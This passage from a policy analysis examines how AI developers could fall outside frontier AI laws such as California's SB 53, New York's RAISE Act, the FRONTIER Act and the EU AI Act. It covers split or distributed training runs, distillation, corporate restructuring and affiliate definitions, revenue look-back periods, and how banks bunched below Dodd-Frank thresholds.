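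These gaps seem more likely to matter by accident than through evasion. A has no reason to give away an expensive model so that an unrelated company can avoid regulation. B would probably start from A's model because that is cheaper than training its own. The law could then fail to cover a very capable model even though nobody tried to evade it. In its General FAQ, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, but that could change as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

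### What cloud providers can see

If a developer divides a run among several cloud providers, the total compute still counts under the law, but no provider sees all of it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers should keep records for regulators and verify what their customers report, as banks already do to prevent money laundering. They think the billing and usage data that providers already hold is probably enough to tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model and to estimate the compute involved. Providers could not tell from this data which data the customer trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test.

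Each provider can add up only its own share of a run. If four providers each host 3 × 10^25 operations of the same run, none of them has a customer above the American threshold, even though the whole run exceeds it. Kryś and colleagues conclude that divided runs will be hard to detect unless cloud providers share information. Sending the records to a government office would probably work better than exchanging them directly, since the providers compete and their customer lists are valuable.

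Biden's executive order, since revoked, would have made cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the reporting to cover domestic customers and AI companies that run their own data centers as well. They warned that developers could move training abroad unless other countries adopted similar rules. SB 53 requires no reporting from cloud providers.

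### Whether distributed training undermines thresholds

Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that new training methods had made compute structuring much more feasible, but they were unsure whether anyone would attempt it. They did not think regulators should abandon compute-based rules, because they expected the largest companies to stay ahead and compute to remain important.

More worryingly, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds in a simulation that a determined developer could use distributed training to exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, even if governments required the registration of all but small clusters of chips and actively searched for hidden ones. Exceeding the EU threshold would take about $31 million of hardware, and exceeding California's about $3.8 billion. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,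 a nonprofit that favors strict limits on AI development, calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" at present but thinks developers might pay it if regulation became a serious obstacle.

Under today's laws, however, a developer would gain little for its money. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion operation would produce a model no better than one trained normally with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A developer could train that model openly in a single data center and still be far below California's threshold. The $31 million operation would produce a model about as good as one trained normally with 6.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Rahman considers this measure of quality too pessimistic in some cases, and larger clusters would waste less compute. In the simulations, spending much more, about $441 million on hardware, produces a model as good as one trained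 normally with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold. Evading a lower threshold would be far cheaper, with about $1.6 million of hardware enough to get around the 10^24 limit in one proposed international agreement.

The simulation also covers training runs much larger than anyone has tried. The largest published run using the methods Rahman models took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of the American threshold. Rahman is confident that distributed training can cross the thresholds but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the exact figures above 10^26 operations.

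Rahman recommends catching hidden runs by tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, inspecting suspected sites and tracing money. He doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much. Tracking chips should work especially well against a divided run, which is less efficient and so needs more chips.

Neither Rahman nor Kryś and colleagues report a real case of a developer splitting its training to avoid a rule. This is only weak evidence that no developer has done so. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and does not require developers to publish the compute figures that might reveal a divided run. In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

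## Distillation from covered models

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability, so the student can fall below a compute threshold even if its developer counts operations honestly. Splitting a training run, by contrast, leaves the total number of operations unchanged, so it avoids the threshold only if the law doesn't require the pieces to be added together.

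In the simplest version, a developer gives the teacher a large set of questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student to reproduce them. Modern teachers' outputs often include reasoning, so the student is trained on worked solutions as well as final answers. A developer that has the teacher's parameters can also train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carries more information than the selected word alone.

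### What the count leaves out

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher model with 500 billion parameters, then uses 10^24 operations to train a much smaller student model. The teacher generates 100 billion tokens of training data for the student. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the data takes about 10^23 operations. If the company keeps only one answer in ten, the teacher has to generate ten times as much, which takes about 10^24 operations.

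| What the developer counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Share of the American threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1 × 10^24 | 1% |
| That and the teacher's answers, including rejected ones | 2 × 10^24 | 2% |
| That and the teacher's training | 2.02 × 10^26 | 202% |

Counting the synthetic data doubles the total but leaves it far below any threshold in force for the most capable models. The total rises substantially only if the teacher's training is counted too.

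The European Commission's guidelines match the middle row, since they count private synthetic data but not the teacher's training. They exempt public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. The company could therefore return to the first row by publishing the teacher's answers, though this would also give them to its competitors.

A developer that buys answers from another company may not know how many the seller generated and threw away. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed letting such developers use documented estimates.

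Casper and colleagues would use the last row, because they consider the teacher's training integral to the student's development. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that V3 had learned from.

The last row has a weakness as a measure of risk, though. Adding the teacher's compute shows that the student had a powerful teacher, but shows little about how much the student learned from it. A student trained on a thousand of the teacher's answers would get almost the same total as one trained on a billion.

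### How much ability passes to the student

DeepSeek gave an early public demonstration of distillation in January 2025, when it used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned several smaller open models on them. The table gives scores on a high-school mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), taken from DeepSeek's paper on R1. The compute figures are rough estimates for pretraining, using the 6 × P × D formula.

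| Model | Parameters | Pretraining compute (10^24 FLOP) | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion (37 billion used per token) | 3.3 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 1.6 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 0.9 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.2 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 14B student got 87% of the teacher's mathematics score with about half the pretraining compute. It did less well in science, where the questions have four choices and guessing would score 25%. Its margin above guessing was 73% of the teacher's, and the 7B student's was only about half. The smallest student lost most of the teacher's ability in both subjects.

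These models are weak evidence for evasion by distillation. The largest student took about as much compute to pretrain as its teacher, and both were below even the EU threshold. DeepSeek also started from models that Alibaba had already trained, so the students did not learn everything from R1.

The experiment did show how much the last stage of training could add. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. It scored 47.0% on a mathematics competition, against 72.6% for the distilled model. Alibaba measured the saving in computing time in its May 2025 report on its Qwen3 models. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 74.4% on the same competition after about 1,800 chip-hours of distillation, compared with 67.6% after about 17,900 chip-hours of reinforcement learning.

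That tenfold saving covers only one stage of training and excludes the compute used for the teacher. A compute threshold also counts the student's pretraining, so the saving on the total would be smaller. Software can also check answers to competition mathematics problems, which makes it easy to select good examples. The results do not show that a skill such as planning a long cyberattack would pass to a small model as easily.

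### Weak teachers and hidden teachers

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes two ways to use distillation to avoid coverage. In one, the teacher is below the threshold. In the other, a developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student below the threshold. The paper calls the hidden teacher "incognito".

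The paper applies the same reasoning to two related techniques. In kickstarting, an existing model gives demonstrations to a new one, which may later surpass it. In reincarnation, developers reuse an earlier model to speed up reinforcement learning.

Using a teacher below the threshold avoids laws that cover training and laws that cover release equally well. If a teacher took 9 × 10^24 operations and its student 5 × 10^24, neither would exceed the EU threshold. The developer gains most if the student becomes better than its teacher, but there is less evidence that this happens. In the main example that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, a kickstarted agent from 2018 needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and finished 42% ahead of it. But the kickstarted agent had several specialist teachers and was not a language model.

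Pistillo and Villalobos's overall estimate of a tenfold saving also calls for caution. They acknowledge that researchers did not design the underlying experiments to measure such savings. The estimate also rests partly on student models about a tenth the size of their teachers, and smaller students are often weaker. Their chart of language models shows the best distilled ones matching ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 4 × 10^25, still well below the American threshold.

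Keeping the teacher private does not avoid coverage under SB 53, because the law applies from the start of training. According to Gluck, a large developer's published safety framework must address risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months. But the law requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a frontier model available to others. The company in the example would never release its teacher, and its student is not a frontier model, so it could sell the student without publishing a report on either.

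The EU's duties depend mainly on whether a developer places a model on the market, so a teacher used only for research seems to escape them. But the European Commission also counts a model as on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A teacher that generated the training data for a commercial student arguably qualifies. The developer could answer that distillation is part of development, which the AI Act exempts before a model goes on sale, and that the finished student runs without the teacher. Under a recital in the Act, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which supports the Commission's position. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found no significant explanation of how the duties apply before release.

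The table assumes that the company with the 2 × 10^26 teacher meets the revenue or spending tests for a large developer.

| Text | Hidden teacher | Student on sale |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE | Developer covered, but no report on release | Not a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer covered | Not a frontier model |
| EU AI Act | Unsettled | Duties of the lower tier only |

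The gap in the American laws is therefore narrower than it appears from the compute figures, because the laws keep the company under supervision even though they exempt the product its customers use.

### Three kinds of student

The case for covering a student depends partly on who trained it. A covered developer that distills its own model knows what the teacher can do and already has the staff and tests to assess the student, so extending its duties would add relatively little work. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) suggests that developers of similar models could avoid duplicate paperwork by reporting on just one of them, while rules that prevent particular risks might have to extend to distilled versions. For example, a company could publish a single description of its security team but test whether each student can help someone make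 biological weapons.

SB 53 is harder to apply when an affiliate trains the student. A parent company could train the teacher and let a subsidiary train and sell the student. The subsidiary would not be a frontier developer, because SB 53 does not expressly add together affiliates' compute. The parent would be a frontier developer, but it would not have released anything. A law could treat an affiliate's student as the parent's own.

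The third kind of student model belongs to an unrelated developer that copies another model's answers without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic complained that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had done this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month.

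These are accusations by competitors, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much ability a student gained, but it does allow a rough estimate of the compute involved. If each of 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training a student with 40 billion parameters on them would take about 8 × 10^21 operations. If the teacher had 500 billion parameters, generating the answers would take another 3 × 10^22. The total is less than a thousandth of the American threshold, so distillation would add little toward it even under a rule that counted the compute used to generate synthetic data.

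A developer that distills another company's model usually does not know how much compute that model took to train, and has no reason to admit copying it. The model's owner has the account records but may not know which of the developer's models were trained on its outputs. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's payments for queries are easier to audit than the compute behind them. Auditing payments helps with ordinary customers, but much less with fraudulent accounts under many names.

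### New York's distillation clause

New York came closest to addressing distillation in law. The RAISE Act, as introduced in March 2025, defined any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, regardless of cost. The amended text that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), limited this to distilled models with a compute cost of more than $5 million.

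At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations. The student in the example would cost about $1.1 million to train, so the clause would not have covered it, even though its teacher was trained with twice the threshold compute.

The definition of "compute cost" made the floor even easier to avoid. It counted only the compute in the "final training run", while the original bill had counted all the compute used in "training a model". A developer could download an open model, fine-tune it on the teacher's answers, and argue that only the fine-tuning was the final run. In early 2025, "s1: Simple test-time scaling" reported fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter open model on 1,000 examples from one of Google's Gemini models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which costs about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

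The wording left other gaps. The New York State Senate text defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that trains a smaller model to have similar or equivalent capabilities to a larger one. A student model as large as its teacher would not qualify. A developer might also avoid the definition by having the teacher score the student's attempts during reinforcement learning instead of supplying answers to copy. The clause applied only to models distilled from a model above the compute threshold, so another model distilled from the student could fall outside it.

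The Act would have dealt with a hidden teacher model better than SB 53 does. It defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model, with exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model" and for evaluation. Using a finished teacher to train a separate student does not clearly fit either exception, so the developer might have needed a safety protocol before distilling, even if it never offered the teacher to a customer.

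When Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 removed the distillation clause. The new definition does not mention the training of the teacher model.

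SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act don't address distillation either. Someone could argue that a student was "trained using" the computing power used to train its teacher, but both texts go on to describe the original training run and later changes to the model. A student is normally a new model or a modified version of a model other than its teacher, so this argument fits the wording poorly.

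### The objection from small developers

Laws that cover a model because it was distilled from a covered model could bring in many companies that legislators never meant to regulate. BurgherGray's *New York’s RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, calls the New York clause a "knowledge distillation trap". It gives the example of a startup with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then needs safety protocols for disasters that could kill 100 people.

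This misreads the 2025 text. The startup's model could have been a frontier model, but a company with $30 million could not have met the Act's $100 million spending test for developers. Gluck noted in an earlier comparison that the distillation clause extended the law to smaller models, while the spending test narrowed the range of developers. In practice, the clause would have applied mainly to student models made by companies that were already covered.

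The objection is much stronger against a rule without a spending test. Pistillo and Villalobos would regulate every student whose teacher exceeds the compute threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. A company that fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand of a chatbot's answers, perhaps to sort customer complaints, would have the duties of a frontier developer. Public web pages also contain a lot of AI-written text, so a developer could unknowingly train on a covered model's outputs.

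Their other proposal is to divide the compute threshold by ten for distilled models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. This would exempt the company whose model sorts complaints, if the model were small enough. But the student in the example would still be far below the US threshold, even if the compute used to generate its synthetic data were counted. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the burden would be manageable because fewer than 40 organizations had trained models above 10^24 operations by the end of 2024. They warned that this number could grow because distillation is cheap, and it very likely has. A team of six had developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

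A cost floor like New York's is simple, but it exempts the cheapest student models, where distillation has saved the most money. Lowering the floor to $100,000 would cover the student in the example, but not the fine-tuning of an open model unless the law also counted the cost of that model's original training. Counting that cost would bring many of the small companies that the floor is meant to exempt back under the law.

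A capability check would fit the risk better. The law could require a covered developer to test each student that it or an affiliate releases, and apply the heavier duties only to students with specified dangerous abilities. The developer would already have suitable tests for the teacher and could compare the two models' results. A small student that lost the teacher's skill at hacking would need no further supervision, however much compute the teacher's training had used. A student made by an unaffiliated developer would need a different route into coverage, such as designation by the regulator, because few small developers could afford to test every model they fine-tuned.

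Legislators could also put more responsibility on the owner of the teacher model. The first RAISE Act required a large developer to describe how it tested whether its model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A stronger version could make the owner liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against mass copying, such as checking who its customers are and investigating unusual query patterns. Owners already have a commercial reason to take these precautions. They might use the rule as an excuse to prohibit harmless distillation by competitors, so a regulator would need to define what counts as reasonable.

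Liability of this kind would help most when the distillation is done by unaffiliated developers abroad, because American regulators can reach the teacher's owner more easily than a foreign developer. It would not work for a teacher whose parameters are public, because anyone can run such a model on their own computers, and its developer has no accounts to monitor and cannot stop the copying. The only chance to assess the risk from its students is before the developer publishes it.

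## Corporate restructuring and the definition of an affiliate

A developer can also leave its training unchanged and divide the work differently among companies. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a developer takes on the heavier duties only if it has trained a large enough model and passes a financial test. If one company trains the model and another earns the money, neither may meet every condition. Both texts include a rule meant to prevent this, which adds the financial figures of the developer's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same controller, but neither text defines "control".

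### A training company and a sales company

Suppose an AI company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has $2 billion in annual revenue and spends $1.2 billion a year on development, so it is a large frontier developer under both texts. Its investors then split it into two companies. TrainCo keeps the researchers, chips and models, while SalesCo takes the customers and brand. TrainCo licenses its models to SalesCo for $10 million a year. The investors cover TrainCo's losses by buying new shares in it, and the money from those share sales does not count as revenue.

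The license fee SalesCo pays TrainCo has to be low because it counts as TrainCo's revenue. A fee of $600 million would make TrainCo large under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act allows much less, about $17 million a year on average.

The table shows the position three years after the split, when the old revenue has dropped out of the federal bill's 36-month window.

| Test | One company | Split, same controller | Split, no common controller |
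|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (revenue) | Large | TrainCo is large | Neither is large |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (revenue and spending) | Large | Depends on how the controller owns them | Neither is large |
| Spending alone, over $1 billion a year | Covered | TrainCo is covered | TrainCo is covered |

TrainCo would still have SB 53's lighter duties. Because SalesCo would be a third party, TrainCo would have to publish a transparency report before giving it a new model, which it would not have to do for an internal transfer. SalesCo, which deals with the public, would have no duties under the law.

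A spending test is harder to avoid in this way because somebody has to pay for the training. The investors would have to divide the research itself among unrelated companies, or pay for some of it in kind. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", so if a friendly cloud company gave TrainCo free computing power, TrainCo could argue that it had paid nothing. The cloud company's costs would count only if it were an affiliate.

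Without common control, though, investors can't ensure that the two companies keep working together. Suppose ten funds each own 10% of both companies and none of them can direct either one. SalesCo could switch to a rival's model next year, and TrainCo could license its next model to another company. The investors would probably want an exclusive contract, shared directors or an option to merge the companies again. Each of these would protect their investment but also give a regulator evidence of common control. The need for such protections is probably the main practical limit on this scheme, but only if courts accept that contracts and shared directors can amount to control.

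### Two definitions of an affiliate

SB 53 uses a conventional definition of an affiliate. According to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, control can be exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". A company's affiliates include its parent, its parent's parent, and other companies with the same owner.

Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's compliance guide, tells developers to check their consolidated gross revenue, including affiliates. Consolidated accounts could give the wrong answer. They normally cover a parent and its subsidiaries, so they would leave out a retailer that the lab's founder owns separately, even though the retailer is an affiliate. They also exclude sales within the group. If a training subsidiary charges a sales subsidiary $300 million and the sales subsidiary earns $300 million from customers, consolidated revenue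 is $300 million, but their separate revenues total $600 million. Only the larger figure exceeds the $500 million threshold, and the statute's definitions do not specify which one to use.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through "such intermediary", or is under common control through it. The definition omits the word "directly", so, read literally, it includes a parent that owns a lab through a holding company but leaves out a parent that owns the lab's shares itself.

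A lab might have spent $3 billion over 36 months and earned $30 million, while its parent has $4 billion in revenue and owns all the lab's shares directly. On a literal reading of the definition, the parent is not an affiliate, so the lab's revenue stays at $30 million and the lab is not a large frontier developer. Companies usually need complicated structures to escape a rule, but here direct ownership, the simplest structure, would be enough. If the parent put a holding company between itself and the lab, the lab would become a large frontier developer.

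This is almost certainly a drafting mistake, since Congress would have no reason to exempt the most common form of ownership. A court might correct it by reading the definition in light of its purpose. But courts are reluctant to add words to a statute, and a defendant could argue that Congress deliberately left out a phrase as familiar as "directly or indirectly." The bill's list of rules for the Commerce Department to write does not include any about affiliates.

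Adding "directly or" would fix the problem, and the revised bill may already do so. Targeted News Service reported that Representative Trahan released a summary of the updated bill on November 19, with the full text to follow.

### What counts as control

If a statute doesn't define control, a court would probably borrow a definition from another law. American securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or otherwise. Merger notification rules use a more mechanical test, under which a company controls another if it holds at least half the voting shares or has a contractual right to name at least half the directors.

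These tests can give a different result from a count of shares. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the commercial company and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation could appoint and remove the company's directors and Microsoft could not, so the foundation had control under either definition despite its slightly smaller stake. OpenAI is large enough to be covered either way, but the same structure could determine whether a lab with $40 million in sales and a rich minority investor is covered.

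It is less clear whether an exclusive cloud contract makes a lab and its provider affiliates. A lab that can train only on one company's chips depends heavily on that company, but this dependence alone does not let the company direct the lab's management. The terms of the contract matter more. A promise to buy computing power from one seller looks like ordinary business unless the seller can also veto new models or changes in leadership, which looks like control.

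The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered such a relationship when it examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. British merger law recognizes three levels of control, the lowest of which is "material influence" over a company's policy. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since reached the next level, actual control of OpenAI's commercial policy. One reason was that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for computing power. An AI law would have counted Microsoft's revenue as OpenAI's if it defined affiliates by material influence, but not if it required a higher level of control.

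The lowest level, material influence, would catch more disguised groups but also many real startups. If a technology giant had material influence over ten small labs, all ten would be its affiliates, and each would meet any revenue test as soon as it trained a large enough model. Some labs might turn down the investment for that reason.

In a joint venture with two equal owners, each owner has control under the American merger-filing test because each holds half the shares. With three equal owners, none has control unless it can name half the board. Three large companies could therefore set up a lab together, and its revenue might be counted without theirs. A test based on the power to direct management would be less predictable, since the owners might always act together or hardly ever agree.

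A nonprofit has no shareholders, so control depends on who appoints its board. If the board chooses its own successors, no outsider controls the nonprofit, even if one donor funds it entirely. A nonprofit TrainCo could then supply a commercial SalesCo without the two being affiliates. But American nonprofits normally record donations as revenue, and neither SB 53 nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act defines "gross revenues". A nonprofit lab that received $600 million in gifts might therefore count as large under SB 53, while a startup that raised the same amount by selling shares would not.

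All of this is hard to check from outside because private companies seldom publish their shareholder agreements. California has to review its definitions every year, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists "external verifiability" among the factors the state must consider. New York's requirement that large developers disclose their owners should help, but a company that wrongly concludes it has no affiliates may not file anything.

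### Who "trained" a model made under contract

A company can also avoid being classed as the developer by paying another firm to develop the model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critique published before the law passed, warned that thresholds can "advantage large buyers who outsource the regulated activity to smaller, exempted parties". It cited an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them could avoid becoming a large frontier developer by licensing another firm's model and customizing it. According to the post, most would probably do this anyway, because training a frontier model is expensive and difficult.

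When a firm licenses a finished model, the original developer keeps whatever duties it already had. It is less clear who has those duties when a firm commissions a model. Suppose a bank with $10 billion in revenue pays a startup $300 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations to the bank's specification. The startup is a frontier developer under SB 53, but if this is its only income, it is not a large one. The bank has enough revenue to be a large frontier developer, but it may not count as a frontier developer.

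SB 53 covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train it. The bank arguably initiated the training by ordering it. But "initiated" may refer only to a developer that has started a run and not finished it, in which case placing an order would not count. The bank would also have to be the one using the computing power. That seems plausible if it rented the chips and the startup's engineers only operated them, but much less so if the startup arranged everything for a fixed price.

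The bank has a weaker defense under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which leaves out the condition about using the computing power. The bill might still not treat the bank as large, because $300 million is well below the $1 billion spending condition. If the bank kept ordering models until it had paid $1 billion within 36 months, those payments would count toward the bank's total, and the startup's costs would count toward the startup's total.

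The EU's AI Act deals with outsourcing more directly. Its definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed by others and places it on the market under its own name. A bank that sold access to the commissioned model under its own brand would be the provider. If only its own staff used the model, the bank's status would be less certain.

Selling a model outright creates another gap. The American definitions apply to whoever trained the model, and Nelson Mullins says a frontier developer keeps its duties for that model even if its later computing use falls below the threshold. The definitions do not mention a buyer or successor. If TrainCo sold its models and then shut down, the buyer could run them without having trained anything, and the company with the duties would no longer exist.

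### What the license-and-hire deals show

Merger control provides good evidence that AI companies choose legal structures with regulators in mind. American law requires companies to notify the government before large acquisitions, but not before hiring people or, in general, taking a nonexclusive license. Since 2024, several large technology companies have each hired a startup's leaders and many of its staff and licensed its technology, leaving the startup as a separate company.

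In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its roughly 70 employees, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models. Buying the company outright at that price would have required a premerger filing. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google made one with Character.AI in August for a reported $2.7 billion. In July 2025 Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding company Windsurf and hire its chief executive. Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq that December was reportedly worth $20 billion.

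The companies also had commercial reasons. Adept said its original plan would have required it to spend much of its attention on raising money for its models. Character.AI planned to rely more on other companies' models, which are cheaper to license than to build. A buyer also gets the people it wants within days and leaves most of the startup's liabilities behind. Speed mattered greatly to Windsurf, which made its deal just after a planned sale to OpenAI collapsed. Avoiding a long merger review is also a commercial advantage, so the legal motive is hard to separate from the others.

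Merger authorities mostly looked past the form of these deals, though they did not stop them:

- In the UK, the CMA decided in September 2024 that Inflection's team, together with the license and the know-how, amounted to a business that Microsoft had acquired. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor.
- The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but Inflection's turnover was below the EU's thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review it anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves.
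- In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly investigated whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review and made inquiries about Amazon and Adept. The Justice Department reportedly looked into Google's deal with Character.AI. Neither agency had challenged any of these deals in court by the start of 2026. That January the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review.

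The European Commission recognized what had happened despite the unusual structure, but it could not act because a figure measured under a different rule was too low. Similarly, a good definition of an affiliate would not bring an AI developer under oversight if the developer still fell below the threshold.

These deals concern competition law, so they are only indirect evidence about safety law. No restructuring meant to avoid an AI safety law appears to be publicly documented. The incentive to restructure has been weak so far because SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Nelson Mullins, whereas a merger authority can block a deal worth billions. Licensing rules such as those in the MONITOR Act would bring the stakes much closer to those of merger review.

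If a similar deal moved a covered developer's staff and a license to its models to another company, the developer would keep its SB 53 duties for the existing models but might no longer employ anyone who understood them. The other company would become covered when it started training a large enough model of its own.

### Look-back periods

A financial test also has to specify a period, and a firm may be able to move income out of it. SB 53 uses the preceding calendar year. Suppose a lab is on course to earn $540 million every year. It could delay the start of $40 million of contracts from December to January and report exactly $500 million. That does not exceed the threshold, so the lab would not count as large the following year. To repeat this, it would have to postpone $80 million at the end of the next year and $120 million the year after. The growing backlog makes this hard to sustain,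 but one year may be enough, since a lab can release several models in that time.

Accounting rules limit how much a lab can shift revenue between periods because they generally tie revenue to when the customer receives the service. A lab can still choose when a service starts, and SB 53's definition does not specify an accounting method.

The FRONTIER Act's July text makes the same trick nearly useless because it tests revenue every month over a 36-month window. A lab that earns $2 million a month will have earned $52 million after 26 months and will meet the revenue condition at the next test. Moving $2 million into the following month delays this by only one month, since New Year has no special importance and each dollar counts in 36 tests. To stay at or below $50 million permanently, the lab would have to keep its average revenue to about $1.4 million a month, which would require giving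 up sales rather than delaying them.

The long window also slows a developer's exit. If a lab earned $100 million evenly over three years and then stopped selling, its three-year total would take 18 months to fall to $50 million. Under SB 53, a developer can leave the large category after a single calendar year at or below the threshold. The longer period will sometimes burden a company that has shrunk, although the models it trained may be as dangerous as before.

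A look-back period works less well when a company restructures. The July text does not specify whether a developer must include a former affiliate's earlier revenue. If a parent sold its sales subsidiary on May 31, the lab could argue on June 1 that the subsidiary was no longer an affiliate and that none of its revenue counted. But the phrase "together with its affiliates," applied to the preceding 36 months, could also mean that revenue earned while the companies were affiliates still counts.

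If investors moved a lab's models and staff to a new company, and no one controlled both companies, the new company would start with no revenue or development spending, however much the old one had accumulated. If it charged low enough license fees, it might never meet the revenue condition.

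## How financial regulators dealt with firms that stayed under the line

American financial regulators have decades of experience with firms that stay just under a threshold. Banks have held down their assets to avoid stricter rules, and one planned to pool hundreds of investors so they would count as a single shareholder. Congress and the regulators have tried several remedies, from raising the threshold to making evasion a crime, with mixed results.

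### Banks just below $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, gave banks new duties when their assets passed $10 billion and more at $50 billion. Above $10 billion, a bank had to run yearly stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe downturn. It was also supervised by the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and faced a cap on the fees it charged shops for debit card payments. Above $50 billion, it faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to write a plan for how it could be wound down in an orderly way if it failed.

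*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) measured how banks responded to the Dodd-Frank Act, using about 40,000 quarterly observations from 2001 to 2019. After the act passed, unusually many banks had assets just under its $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. No such excess appeared before the act, or just under $20 billion and $40 billion afterwards, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain the pattern.

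The size of the excess also reveals what the rules cost. For the largest bank that still chooses to shrink, the lost profit equals the cost of complying. In the model, that cost as a share of yearly profit is

τ = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

where d is the natural logarithm of the size this bank would otherwise have chosen, divided by the threshold.

Alvero and colleagues estimate that the duties starting at $10 billion in assets cost a bank 0.41% of its profit and that those starting at $50 billion cost another 0.11%. These estimates imply that banks that would otherwise have grown to as much as $11 billion stayed at $10 billion. At the higher threshold, only banks that would have grown to between $50 billion and about $52.4 billion held back.

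In the model, a bank that shrinks from $11 billion to $10 billion loses 9% of its assets but only 0.4% of its profit, because the last assets it adds earn little more than they cost to fund. Even rules that cost little to comply with can therefore cause visible bunching. The company in the earlier bunching example had much more to lose by staying small, since it made 20 cents on every extra dollar of revenue.

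The total cost was $4.16 million for a bank with $50 billion in assets, which typically makes about $800 million a year. That would pay about 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher, which fits anecdotal evidence that they exaggerate when lobbying for relief. But the bunching estimate could be too low if banks that expected to outgrow the threshold soon didn't try to stay below it.

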